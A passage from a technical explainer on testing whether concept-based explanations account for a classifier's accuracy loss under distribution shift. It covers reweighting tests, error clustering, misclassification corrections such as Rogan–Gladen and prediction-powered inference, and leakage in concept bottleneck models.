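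$$E_s[Z_0 \mid A] = \frac{E_0[w\,\ell \mid A]}{E_0[w \mid A]}$$

In the example, political comments get a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and the others get 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Out of 100 short source comments, the 20 political ones count as 50, and the 80 others also count as 50. The weighted error is 20 percent, so the change in the share of political comments explains the whole covariate part.

Anger is a possible alternative explanation. Suppose 70 percent of political comments and 10 percent of other comments are angry in both domains, and that anger itself doesn't affect the classifier's errors. The share of angry comments then rises from 22 to 40 percent because more comments are political. The weights are 0.40/0.22 ≈ 1.82 for angry comments and 0.60/0.78 ≈ 0.77 for the rest. Weighting by anger raises the share of political comments from 20 to 30 percent because political comments are more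 often angry.

| Weights based on | Expected error on short comments | Covariate loss left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source data as they are) | 14% | 6 points |
| Anger | 16% | 4 points |
| Politics | 20% | 0 points |

With a tolerance of 2 points, politics adequately explains this loss, but anger does not. The analyst can also test the two together using the frequencies of the four label combinations.

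Weighting makes the source sample less informative. With the weights for politics, 100 short comments carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The loss is greater when a concept was rare in the source and is common in the target. If the concept never occurred in the source, its weight is infinite and the analyst cannot test it. The analyst therefore could not use this design in the toxicity study to test whether mentioning women itself caused the errors.

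For an outcome shift, the analyst instead fits a model that predicts the target outcomes from the concept label and the source probability $\mu_0(x)$. The detailed test then checks whether this simple model reproduces the rise in the classifier's error.

This design handles missing concepts better than the first. If the right concept is not on the list, a sufficiently powerful test will reject all the candidates, and the analyst will know that there is a harm but have no explanation for it. However, the aggregate test still has to model errors and density ratios in 768 dimensions, and it is still vulnerable to collider bias.

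### When a weak test looks like an explanation

Both designs flag a concept when the test does not reject it, so with too little data they will flag many concepts, including false explanations. A concept that didn't change at all is the least worrying case. All its weights equal 1, so its detailed test is essentially the aggregate test and should reject if the aggregate test did. A concept like anger is more worrying, because it often occurs together with the real cause and so accounts for part of the loss.

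The running example shows how often this could happen. To keep the calculation simple, we assume the analyst knows to test short comments. We also assume that the aggregate and detailed estimates have the same random error, with a standard error of 1.1 points for 1,000 short comments per domain. The tolerance is 2 points, so the loss of 6 points exceeds it by 4, while the 4 points not explained by anger exceed it by only 2.

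| Short comments per domain in the test data | Chance that the aggregate test detects the harm | Chance that it then flags anger as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 54% |
| 500 | 82% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 42% |
| 2,000 | nearly 100% | 18% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

With 1,000 short comments, the analyst will almost certainly detect the harm but will accept a false explanation about 40% of the time. Short comments are a tenth of the data, so collecting 1,000 of them requires 10,000 test comments per domain.

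The debiased estimates add to the problem. Singh and colleagues found in simulations that the correction reduced the power of the detailed tests, so SHIFT was likely to flag more variables than necessary. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to avoid missing a possible remedy. A human expert then has to find the real cause among the flagged variables, as in the readmission case, where someone checked how the hospitals had recorded emergency visits.

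An analyst who wants positive evidence that a concept explains the loss can estimate how much of the loss it leaves unexplained and require the upper confidence limit to be below the tolerance. If the estimate for politics is zero, the one-sided 95 percent limit is 5.7 points with 100 short comments and 1.8 points with 1,000. At a tolerance of 2 points, only the larger sample supports politics as the explanation, and only for short comments.

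*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) also measures what an explanation leaves out, but it explains changes in a model's average prediction. It defines subgroups with decision trees and attributes the change to shifts in how common these subgroups are. In one case, a model's predicted rate of breast cancer fell by 25.3 points between an early group of patients and later ones. Changes in the frequencies of one tree's subgroups explained all but 0.4 percent of the fall. The method does not test for harm, because an average prediction can stay the same while errors increase. However, reporting the unexplained share makes a partial explanation easy to recognize.

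### Grouping a model's errors by concept

Another approach looks for concepts that a CBM's mistakes have in common. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) searches for *error slices*, which are groups of inputs on which a model fails for a common reason. The method starts with the validation inputs that the CBM misclassified and proceeds in three steps.

1. **Select concepts that affect the errors.** For each misclassified input, the method sets one concept at a time to "absent" and to "present" and measures how much the predicted outcome changes. If $s_i$ is the score for concept $i$, $\hat y$ the original prediction, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ the altered ones, the concept's influence is
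$$T_i = (1 - s_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + s_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$
where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The method averages this over the errors in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest values.
2. **Cluster the errors.** It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the logits of the selected concepts. Additional training terms encourage each cluster to contain inputs with similar true concepts and similar predicted ones.
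3. **Name the clusters.** It changes each concept again and measures how much this affects which cluster an input belongs to. The concepts with the largest effect become the description of the cluster.

The first step can underrate concepts that the model gets confidently wrong. If an absent concept has a score of 0.99, the correction to "absent" has a weight of only 0.01.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with known error groups, such as land birds photographed over water. They matched each known group with the most similar cluster and used two measures: the share of the cluster's ten most typical images that belonged to the group, and the share of the whole cluster that did. For CBMs with sequential training, the results were as follows:

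| Dataset | Top ten images: CB-SLICE | Top ten images: best of five other methods | Whole cluster: CB-SLICE | Whole cluster: best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

CB-SLICE was clearly better on the faces and digits, but its advantage on the ten most typical images was small for the birds and absent for the cats and dogs. The benchmarks also suited CB-SLICE because the concept lists included the properties that defined many of the known groups, such as the background behind a bird. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when concepts are noisy or missing.

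The clusters can help an analyst decide what to repair. In one cluster of land birds misclassified as water birds, the CBM had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, so this mistake pushed the outcome predictor toward the wrong answer. Better concept predictions would fix this kind of error. In other clusters, the CBM predicted every important concept correctly but still got the outcome wrong, usually because the combination of concepts was rare in the training data. Adding more examples of the rare combination would fix those errors.

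However, CB-SLICE does not test for a shift. It uses errors from a single dataset, so a cluster may describe a weakness that the model had all along. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the steps. A language model first proposes descriptions of failures, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model then scores how well each object in the images fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises. This checks a named hypothesis, but only within one domain, so it does not test for a shift either.

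An analyst could combine CB-SLICE with SHIFT by using a CB-SLICE cluster as the candidate subgroup. The mixture model can assign any input to a cluster, including inputs the CBM classified correctly, so the same rule applies to both domains. The analyst would learn the clusters from one part of the target data, then use the remaining data from both domains to test whether accuracy within a cluster has fallen. If the classifier under study is not a CBM, the clusters would have to come from that classifier's errors. The first step would then no longer work as described, because changing a concept would not change the classifier's prediction.

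## When predicted concepts are wrong

The frequency tests and both SHIFT designs assume the predictor's labels are correct. If the predictor's fidelity differs between the domains, a test on its labels can detect a change in the concept when only the predictor's errors have changed.

### How errors change a concept's frequency

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no predictor. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of inputs with the concept that it labels "yes", and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of inputs without the concept that it labels "no". If the concept's true frequency is $q$, its predicted frequency is

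$$\hat q = q\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-q)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

The first term counts the correct "yes" labels, and the second counts the false ones.

Suppose 20 percent of the comments are political in both domains, and the predictor's sensitivity is 0.90 in both. Its specificity is 0.95 in the source but 0.85 in the target, where people also write about voting for singers in a talent show. The predicted frequency is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22 percent in the source and 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30 percent in the target. The analyst sees political comments rise by 8 percentage points, although the true frequency is the same. With 500 comments per domain, the p-value is about 0.004, and collecting more comments makes it smaller.

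Errors can also hide a real change. If the share of political comments rises from 20 to 30 percent while sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.62, and specificity stays at 0.95, the predicted share is about 22 percent in both domains.

With subscripts 0 and 1 for the source and the target, the change in predicted frequency has three parts:

$$\hat q_1-\hat q_0 = (\mathrm{Se}_0+\mathrm{Sp}_0-1)(q_1-q_0) + q_1(\mathrm{Se}_1-\mathrm{Se}_0) + (1-q_1)(\mathrm{Sp}_0-\mathrm{Sp}_1)$$

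Only the first part reflects a change in the concept. If the error rates are the same in both domains, the other two parts are zero, and the errors only shrink the real change. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a real rise of 10 percentage points appears as a rise of 8.5.

The last part is weighted by $1-q_1$, so specificity matters most for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 2 percent of inputs, and specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97 while sensitivity stays at 0.90. The predictor's accuracy falls only from 98.8 to 96.9 percent, but the predicted frequency rises from 2.8 to 4.7 percent.

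Sensitivity can change even if the predictor treats each kind of comment as before. Suppose it detects every political comment that names a politician and half of those that do not. Its sensitivity is 0.90 if 80 percent of political comments name a politician, but 0.70 if only 40 percent do.

### How errors dilute a loss of accuracy

Errors also weaken tests for harmed subgroups. Suppose the predictor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 in both domains, and labels 30 percent of the comments political. Correctly labeled political comments make up 18 percent of the data, so only 0.18/0.30 = 60 percent of the predicted group is political. If the toxicity classifier loses 8 points of accuracy on political comments and none on the others, its accuracy in the predicted group falls by 0.60 × 8 = 4.8 points. A test with a tolerance of 5 points will miss the harm in this group however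 large the sample. Even with a tolerance of zero, the test needs about 2.8 times as many comments from the group as it would with correct labels.

The figure of 4.8 points is based on the assumption that the predictor's errors are unrelated to the loss. They may be related when the predictor and the classifier use the same embedding, since both may misclassify an unusual political comment. If accuracy falls by 35 points on the political comments that the predictor misses and by 5 points on those it detects, the average loss is still 8 points, but the loss in the predicted group is only 3 points.

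A change in specificity can hide the loss in accuracy. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 70 to 62 percent on political comments and stays at 95 percent on the others. If specificity is 0.95 in the source and 0.85 in the target, as in the first example, the comments predicted to be political are 82 percent political in the source and 60 percent political in the target. Accuracy in this predicted group rises slightly, from 74.5 to 75.2 percent, because a larger share of the target group is nonpolitical comments mislabeled as political, which are easier to classify.

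### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A predictor's error rates can change sharply when it has learned to recognize something that usually accompanies the concept. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this with 38,400 synthetic photographs of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A predictor that infers the crown's color from the species, rather than from the crown itself, will still predict blue.

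Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay despite such requests. The researchers therefore generated each image alongside a second one, which showed a bird with the desired attribute, and linked the two during the early steps. For each pair of species and attribute, they produced 500 images and kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked a sample. The final set covers 33 species and 768 pairs.

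Several CBMs trained on the real bird photographs had concept accuracies of up to about 97 percent on ordinary test images. None recognized the new attribute in more than 45.7 percent of the synthetic images, whereas people recognized it in 94.0 percent. A standard CBM with independent training recognized the new attribute in 40.8 percent of the images and correctly dropped the old one in 51.6 percent, which is no better than chance. Another model almost never predicted the old attribute, but only because it predicted that nearly every attribute was absent, and it recognized the new attribute in just 0.4 percent of the images.

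The majority-vote labels for each species are one possible cause. On the 17 attributes that Bader and colleagues compared, only 57.5 percent of the annotations for individual photographs agreed with the species label. But CBMs trained on the individual annotations did even worse, recognizing the new attribute at most 32.8 percent of the time. These annotations are noisy, and they come from the same photographs, in which blue jays always have blue crowns.

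Vision-language models such as CLIP had similar trouble. When choosing among the possible values of an attribute, the best of them chose the new value 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people and 9.3 percent for random guessing. The visual question-answering model that filtered the images can recognize many of the new attributes, but the benchmark cannot measure how often it does so, because the researchers discarded the images on which it failed.

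A shift test with these CBMs would probably miss a change within a species, but it could detect a change in which species appear, because the usual attributes differ between species. SUB is a harsh test because every image contains an unfamiliar combination. In most real target domains, only some inputs would contain one, so the error rates would change less.

Noise, blur and pixelation can also change a photograph's predicted concept scores, even though they don't change what it shows. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one way a CBM can fail. It reports that predictions made through concepts were not necessarily more robust to such alterations than predictions made directly from an embedding.

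One remedy uses unlabeled target data to adjust the concept vectors until the concept scores within each class have roughly the same distribution as in the source data. This raised the accuracy of outcome predictions by up to 28 percent. Using it before a shift test would be a mistake, however, because it would also remove real changes in how common a concept is within a class.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

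Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a result from the theory of domain adaptation to limit how much worse a concept predictor can become. Let $e_{\text{train}}$ be its expected error on data like its training data, and $e_{\text{new}}$ its expected error on the data under study. Then, with high probability,

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

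The divergence $\hat d$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart. If a domain classifier is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of held-out inputs, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited sample size. $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that a single predictor could achieve on both datasets, and it is small if the concept has the same meaning in both and the embedding represents it well.

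The bound is usually too loose to be useful. If the domain classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time, half the divergence is 0.8, so the bound allows the concept error to rise by 80 percentage points. The divergence is more useful for comparing possible training sets, and estimating it requires no concept labels from the new data. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the correlation between the divergence and the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 when they paired the bird photographs with a general collection of labeled images.

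In a shift test, however, the divergence also measures the shift the analyst wants to explain. A large value may mean that political comments have become more common, which does not harm a good predictor, or that people now write about politics in a way the predictor does not recognize. A large value is therefore a reason to check the labels, but it does not show which change has occurred.

The synthetic images come from the Elements dataset and show geometric objects that vary in shape, color and texture. The task was to classify images of a single object. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept predictors on four kinds of data, always with correct concept labels. To predict the class from the concepts, they compared an outcome predictor trained on the predicted concepts with the true rule that connects concepts to classes.

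| Training data for the concept predictor | Concept accuracy on such data | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained outcome predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| A distant dataset, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

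The concept predictor trained on the distant dataset was 98 percent accurate on that dataset but only 77 percent accurate on the task. The trained outcome predictor still classified every image correctly, because it had learned how the wrong concept predictions related to the classes. The true rule is fixed, so its accuracy fell to 21 percent, compared with about 3 percent for guessing among the 36 classes. A shift test is vulnerable to the same errors because it also interprets each concept by its name. The trained outcome predictor's perfect accuracy does not reveal this problem, and even random projections of an embedding can support an accurate classifier.

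The predictor trained on several objects that all had the concept made a different mistake. Its yes-or-no labels were right only 70 percent of the time, even though its concept vectors pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the ideal ones, and the true rule reached 99 percent. Most likely, the scores ranked the images well but the threshold was wrong for images of a single object. An analyst could correct the threshold with a few labeled images, whereas a wrong direction requires a new predictor.

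### Random and systematic errors in surrogate labels

Training on the data under study avoids this problem but requires labels for that data. If a model supplies surrogate labels, the effect of its errors on the concept predictor depends on their pattern as well as their number.

Let $c$ be the true label, $\tilde c$ the surrogate label, $s$ the predictor's score and $z_k$ a coordinate of the embedding. Training a logistic regression on the surrogate labels stops when $E[(s-\tilde c)\,z_k] = 0$ for every coordinate. With the true labels, it would stop when $E[(s-c)\,z_k] = 0$. At the weights learned from the surrogate labels,

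$$E[(s-c)\,z_k] = E[(s-\tilde c)\,z_k] + E[(\tilde c-c)\,z_k] = E[(\tilde c-c)\,z_k]$$

The learned weights are also the best ones for the true labels if the product of the labeling error and each embedding coordinate averages to zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that random errors can cancel out, while errors that follow a pattern in the embedding cause the predictor to learn the wrong concept, as when a model reports a boat whenever it detects water.

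A model that mistakes water for boats produces a false alarm in a shift test. Suppose boats appear in 10 percent of the images in both domains, and water without a boat appears in 5 percent of the source images and 15 percent of the target images. If the model predicts a boat in all of these images, it predicts boats in 15 percent of the source and 25 percent of the target.

In experiments on Elements, a set of images of plain shapes on a white background, a concept predictor trained with 25 percent of the correct labels flipped at random was still right 98 percent of the time. With labels from CLIP, however, it agreed with 79 percent of its training labels but was right only 56 percent of the time. Labels from the object detector used in VLG-CBM gave a concept accuracy of 85 percent, but applying the true rule to the predicted concepts classified only 4 percent of the images correctly. The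 detector often missed concepts that were present. Each object has only one shape, one color and one texture, so most of the correct labels are "no", and a predictor can be fairly accurate while missing most of the concepts that are present. Models like CLIP and the detector usually learn from photographs, which differ greatly from these images, so the errors may be smaller on ordinary pictures.

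The paper proposes comparing sources of surrogate labels by how strongly their labeling errors correlate with the embedding. The detector had the lowest average correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP. But the true rule performed much worse with the detector's concepts, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to which labels to use.

Random errors can also do some harm in a shift test. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a predictor that fits them well gives scores of about 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, instead of 1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 still produces the right labels, but the average score does not match the concept's frequency. If that frequency rises from 20 to 30 percent, the average score rises only from 0.35 to 0.40.

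### False conclusions from model-made labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in model-made labels change the result of a statistical test. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models for 37 social science labeling tasks. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the models' labels and once with human labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. Testing this hypothesis is a test for a change in concept frequency, with the two parties as the domains.

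Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about 50 percent. With labels from GPT-4o, the tests found a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none, about five times the nominal rate. They missed 32 percent of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4 percent.

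In one task, some models labeled accurately, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false positives) of 0.93, yet half of the conclusions were wrong. A single accuracy figure does not show whether the error rates are the same in the two groups, and a small difference in those rates can be enough to produce a wrong conclusion.

Some of the disagreement would occur even with very good labels. Baumann and colleagues counted a difference as real if the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05, so p-values of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other count as an error. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, at a rate approaching 70 percent, but the tests also made many errors far from it. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones should label more accurately, although the gains from using larger models were already shrinking.

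The choice of model and prompt could also cause errors. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. The analyst should therefore choose the model and prompt before the test, as with the thresholds, or report every combination tried.

### Checking the predictor in both domains

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a random sample from each domain and compare the predictor's error rates. In the first example, about 170 labeled comments per domain would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.85. Only about 34 of the comments in each domain would be political, so the estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

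A check of this size can miss errors that matter. It would usually not detect a 3-point drop in specificity, but that drop would raise the predicted frequency by 2.4 points. With 10,000 unlabeled comments per domain, this false change would be highly statistically significant. Using the human labels to correct the estimate is safer than using them only for a pass-or-fail check.

### Correcting for misclassification

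If the analyst knows the error rates, the formula for predicted frequency can be solved for the true one:

$$q = \frac{\hat q + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20 percent for the source and (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 20 percent for the target, so the false alarm disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the estimator to language models that grade answers and shows how to choose which answers people should label to shorten the confidence interval.

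Estimating the error rates once and using them everywhere reduces the need for expensive human labels, but it assumes the rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which acknowledges this assumption, estimated a model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labeled pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used them to correct the model's labels for 65,704 pairs.

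The assumption is most dangerous when the analyst compares domains. In the example, using the source's error rates for both domains gives a corrected target frequency of (0.30 − 0.05)/0.85 = 29.4 percent. The correction therefore increases the false rise from 8 points to 9.4. The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, so it magnifies any error in the rates, and it does so more when the predictor is worse.

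*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which a language model judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology questions correctly. Here the two models' answers are the domains and "correct" is the concept. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95 percent interval 19.4 to 49.3). The correction with separate error rates gave an estimate near zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma's answers, with Se + Sp − 1 equal to about 0.09.

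Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each group and the difference between groups. If the value is low, no correction will be precise. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but a small one is not enough to justify them. In a second case, with mathematics questions, the difference was not significant, but the correction with shared error rates still found a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

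The correction also fails if the predictor never outputs "yes". The numerator is then zero or negative, so the estimated frequency is at most zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which a language model checking conversations found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to estimate the average error without separating sensitivity from specificity. In each domain, the analyst averages the predicted labels over the large unlabeled sample, then adds the average of human label minus predicted label in a small random sample. In the target domain, this gives 30 percent plus an average difference of −10 points, or 20 percent. A refinement called PPI++ gives the predictions less weight when they are poor, and relies almost entirely on the human labels when the predictions are useless.

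*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Its formulas give the following results for the running example, where the true change is zero, with 10,000 predicted labels and 200 separate human labels per domain.

| Method | Expected estimate of the change | Standard error |
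|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels without correction | +8.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, source error rates for both domains | +9.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | 3.9 points |
| Human labels only | 0 | 4.0 points |
| PPI | 0 | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0 | 2.7 points |

The two wrong estimates have by far the smallest standard errors, so they look the most convincing. Among the sound methods, Rogan–Gladen with separate rates is hardly better than ignoring the predictor. PPI++ is as precise as using about 440 human labels per domain alone, so the predictor roughly doubles the effective number of human labels, but the estimate is still less precise than one would expect from 10,000 labels.

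These methods assume that the labeled inputs are a random sample from the domain. If annotators label only the clearest comments, or only comments from the source, the correction may be wrong in the target.

### Choosing which inputs people label

Random samples are inefficient for rare concepts, since 200 comments will contain only about four with a concept that occurs in 2 percent of them. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) lets the analyst label some kinds of input more often than others, as long as every input has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Let $g$ be the predicted value for an input, $\rho$ its chance of selection, and $r$ equal to 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. DSL replaces the label with

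$$g + \frac{r}{\rho}\,(c - g)$$

Inputs without a human label keep their prediction. Suppose a comment has a predicted value of 0.86 for politics and a 2 percent chance of being selected for labeling, and the annotator finds that it is not political. Its new value is 0.86 − 0.86/0.02 = −42.1. This number is meaningful only as part of an average, where it also corrects for the about 49 similar comments that nobody checked. SHIFT's estimates also add weighted errors to a model's predictions.

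*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average, however bad the predictions are, because the analyst controls the selection. However, the estimate is unstable when some selection probabilities are very small.

The evidence on how well these corrections work in practice is mixed. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four collections of texts. On average, both methods gave estimates closer to those from a fully labeled dataset than the expert labels alone did, and DSL's estimates were the closest. But on one collection DSL did worse than the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

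Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results. Corrections brought false alarms down to about the intended rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, at about 20 percent. Their study compared decisions about significance, while the other study compared the size of the errors in the estimates. For a simple comparison of frequencies with a few hundred labels per domain, the theory supports using PPI++, and an estimate from the human labels alone is a useful check on it.

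The number of human judgments needed grows with the number of concepts. Labeling 200 comments per domain for each of 112 concepts takes 44,800 judgments. An analyst can instead screen all the concepts with predicted labels, then collect human labels for only the five that seem to have changed most, which takes 2,000 judgments. If the labeled comments weren't used in the screening, tests on them are still valid with a correction for five tests. This procedure can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a real change hidden by a fall in sensitivity, because that concept will not be among the five.

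All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, although the annotations of the bird photographs show how unreliable they can be. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes combining several imperfect measurements when no reliable labels exist. For concepts, these measurements could come from different language models or differently worded questions. But models trained on similar data may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

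## When a concept score carries other information

A concept predictor can mislead a shift test even if all its yes-or-no labels are right. Suppose a predictor for the concept "outdoor" scores outdoor photographs 0.8 and indoor ones 0.2, but adds 0.1 to the score of any photograph from camera B, perhaps because that camera produces brighter pictures. Half of each camera's photographs are outdoor in both domains. The only change is in camera B's share of the photographs, which rises from 10 percent in the source to 70 percent in the target.

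| Photographs | Score | Label at a threshold of 0.5 | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, camera A | 0.8 | yes | 45% | 15% |
| Outdoor, camera B | 0.9 | yes | 5% | 35% |
| Indoor, camera A | 0.2 | no | 45% | 15% |
| Indoor, camera B | 0.3 | no | 5% | 35% |

The average score rises from 0.51 to 0.57. With 500 photographs per domain, a test that compares the averages gives a p-value of about 0.002. Outdoor photographs score 0.6 higher than indoor ones, so a 10-point rise in the share of outdoor photographs would produce the same increase of 0.06. A KS test detects the change even more easily. A score of 0.2 occurs in 45 percent of the source but only 15 percent of the target, and a gap of 30 points would usually be significant with only 100 photographs per domain. The labels show no change, because exactly half of them are "yes" in both domains.

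This is leakage without error: the score separates outdoor from indoor photographs perfectly, but it also contains information about the camera. In general, the distribution of scores in domain $d$ is

$$p_d(s) = \sum_{c} P_d(c)\,p_d(s \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the true value of the concept. A change in the scores reflects a change in the concept's frequency only if $p_d(s \mid c)$ is the same in both domains. The scores can still vary among inputs that share the concept. For example, a large yellow bill may score higher than a small one, which does no harm as long as the mix of large and small bills stays the same.

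### Measuring leakage

Researchers usually define leakage in terms of *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the scores add to what the true concepts already reveal about the outcome:

$$I(y; s \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid s, c)$$

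Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes this *task leakage* from *inter-concept leakage*, in which one concept's score contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label does.

Both measures would miss the camera if the outcome did not depend on it and no listed concept described it. The broader measure $I(s; x \mid c)$ counts all the information the score carries about the input beyond the concept. In the example, it is 0.47 bits in the source and 0.88 bits in the target, because the score and the true concept together identify the camera. This measure suits a shift test better because the test involves no outcome, but it also counts harmless variation, such as the size of the bill.

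### How training permits leakage

Joint training rewards leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concept labels can't distinguish them. But the concept predictor can give cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail and do the opposite for dogs. Changing a cat's scores from 0.95 each to 0.96 and 0.94 raises the concept loss by only about 0.0001, while the outcome loss can fall by as much as 0.69, the loss from guessing between two animals. In a shift test, an increase in cats would then look like more fur and fewer tails.

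A single concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In an early experiment, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, predicted the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays using one of ten clinical concepts at a time. With the concept's true value, the root-mean-square error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. With the score from a jointly trained model, it was 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. With the score from a concept predictor trained on concept labels alone, it was 0.56 to 0.79, close to the results with the true values.

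Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even with separate training, which these results had suggested would solve the problem. They trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, then used its scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. Predictions from the scores were 69 percent accurate, although the true concept labels were "no" for every image and so allowed no better than a 50 percent guess.

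This happens because a continuous score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Among digits that aren't fours, some look more like a four than others, so they score higher on "is a 4". If the target domain contained more of those digits, the scores would rise even though neither domain had any fours.

For a linear predictor, the average logit of concept $j$ changes by

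$$w_j \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average embeddings in the source and the target. Any movement of the embeddings along $w_j$ changes the score, whatever caused it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically: projecting the data onto the concept weights preserves some of the data's structure. Take the earlier three-coordinate predictors, with weights of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for politics and (−0.5, −1.0, 1.5) for anger. If the target comments are angrier and their average embedding moves by 0.4 in the direction of the anger weights, the anger logit rises by 0.75. The politics logit rises by 0.16, even if the comments are no more political.

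Leaking extra information through concept scores improves a model's predictions more when relevant concepts are missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concept labels for only two. Those two labels determine the outcome only when they agree, which is half of the time. A jointly trained model still reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that used the two true labels. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing third property with an AUC of about 0.75, although the properties were unrelated in the data.

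### Enough information, but not only that information

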